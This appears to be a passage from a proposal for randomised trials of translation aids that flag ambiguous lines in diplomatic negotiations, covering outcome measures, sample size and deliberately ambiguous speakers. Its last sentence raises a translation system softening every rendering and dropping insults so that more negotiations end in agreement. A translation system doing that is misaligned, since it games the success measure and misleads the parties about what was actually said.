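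Human trials can follow. *Facilitating Global Team Meetings Between Language-Based Subgroups* (2022) studied machine translation in meetings by randomly assigning 80 people, half of them native speakers of English and half of Mandarin, to teams of four. A trial of flags could use retired diplomats and privately tell each speaker what an ambiguous line is supposed to mean, so that the researchers know the right reading. The researchers would randomly choose which negotiations had flags.

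The main outcome should be whether the reply suits what the speaker meant. If 30% of replies to ambiguous lines are unsuitable without flags and 15% with them, *r* is about 0.5. The time lost and the number of sound renderings that people reject would give an estimate of *c*. A third group could receive flags on randomly chosen phrases, to show whether the notes help because of their content or just because they make people slow down.

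Such a trial would need about 120 negotiations with flags and 120 without to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 30% to 15%, if each negotiation contained one ambiguous line. Eighty people in teams of four make only 20 teams. Putting several ambiguous lines in each negotiation would help, but less than running a separate negotiation for each line, because people who misread one line may be more likely to misread the next.

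Some speakers should have instructions to stay ambiguous. In those negotiations, a shared system does well if it does not make the speaker choose a meaning in front of everyone. An own-side system does well if it privately tells its delegation what the other side may claim later.

A week after each negotiation, the researchers should ask each participant separately what the other side promised and what it threatened to do, and compare the answers with the speakers' private instructions. They should not measure success by the share of negotiations that end in agreement, because a system could raise that share by softening every rendering and never mentioning an insult.
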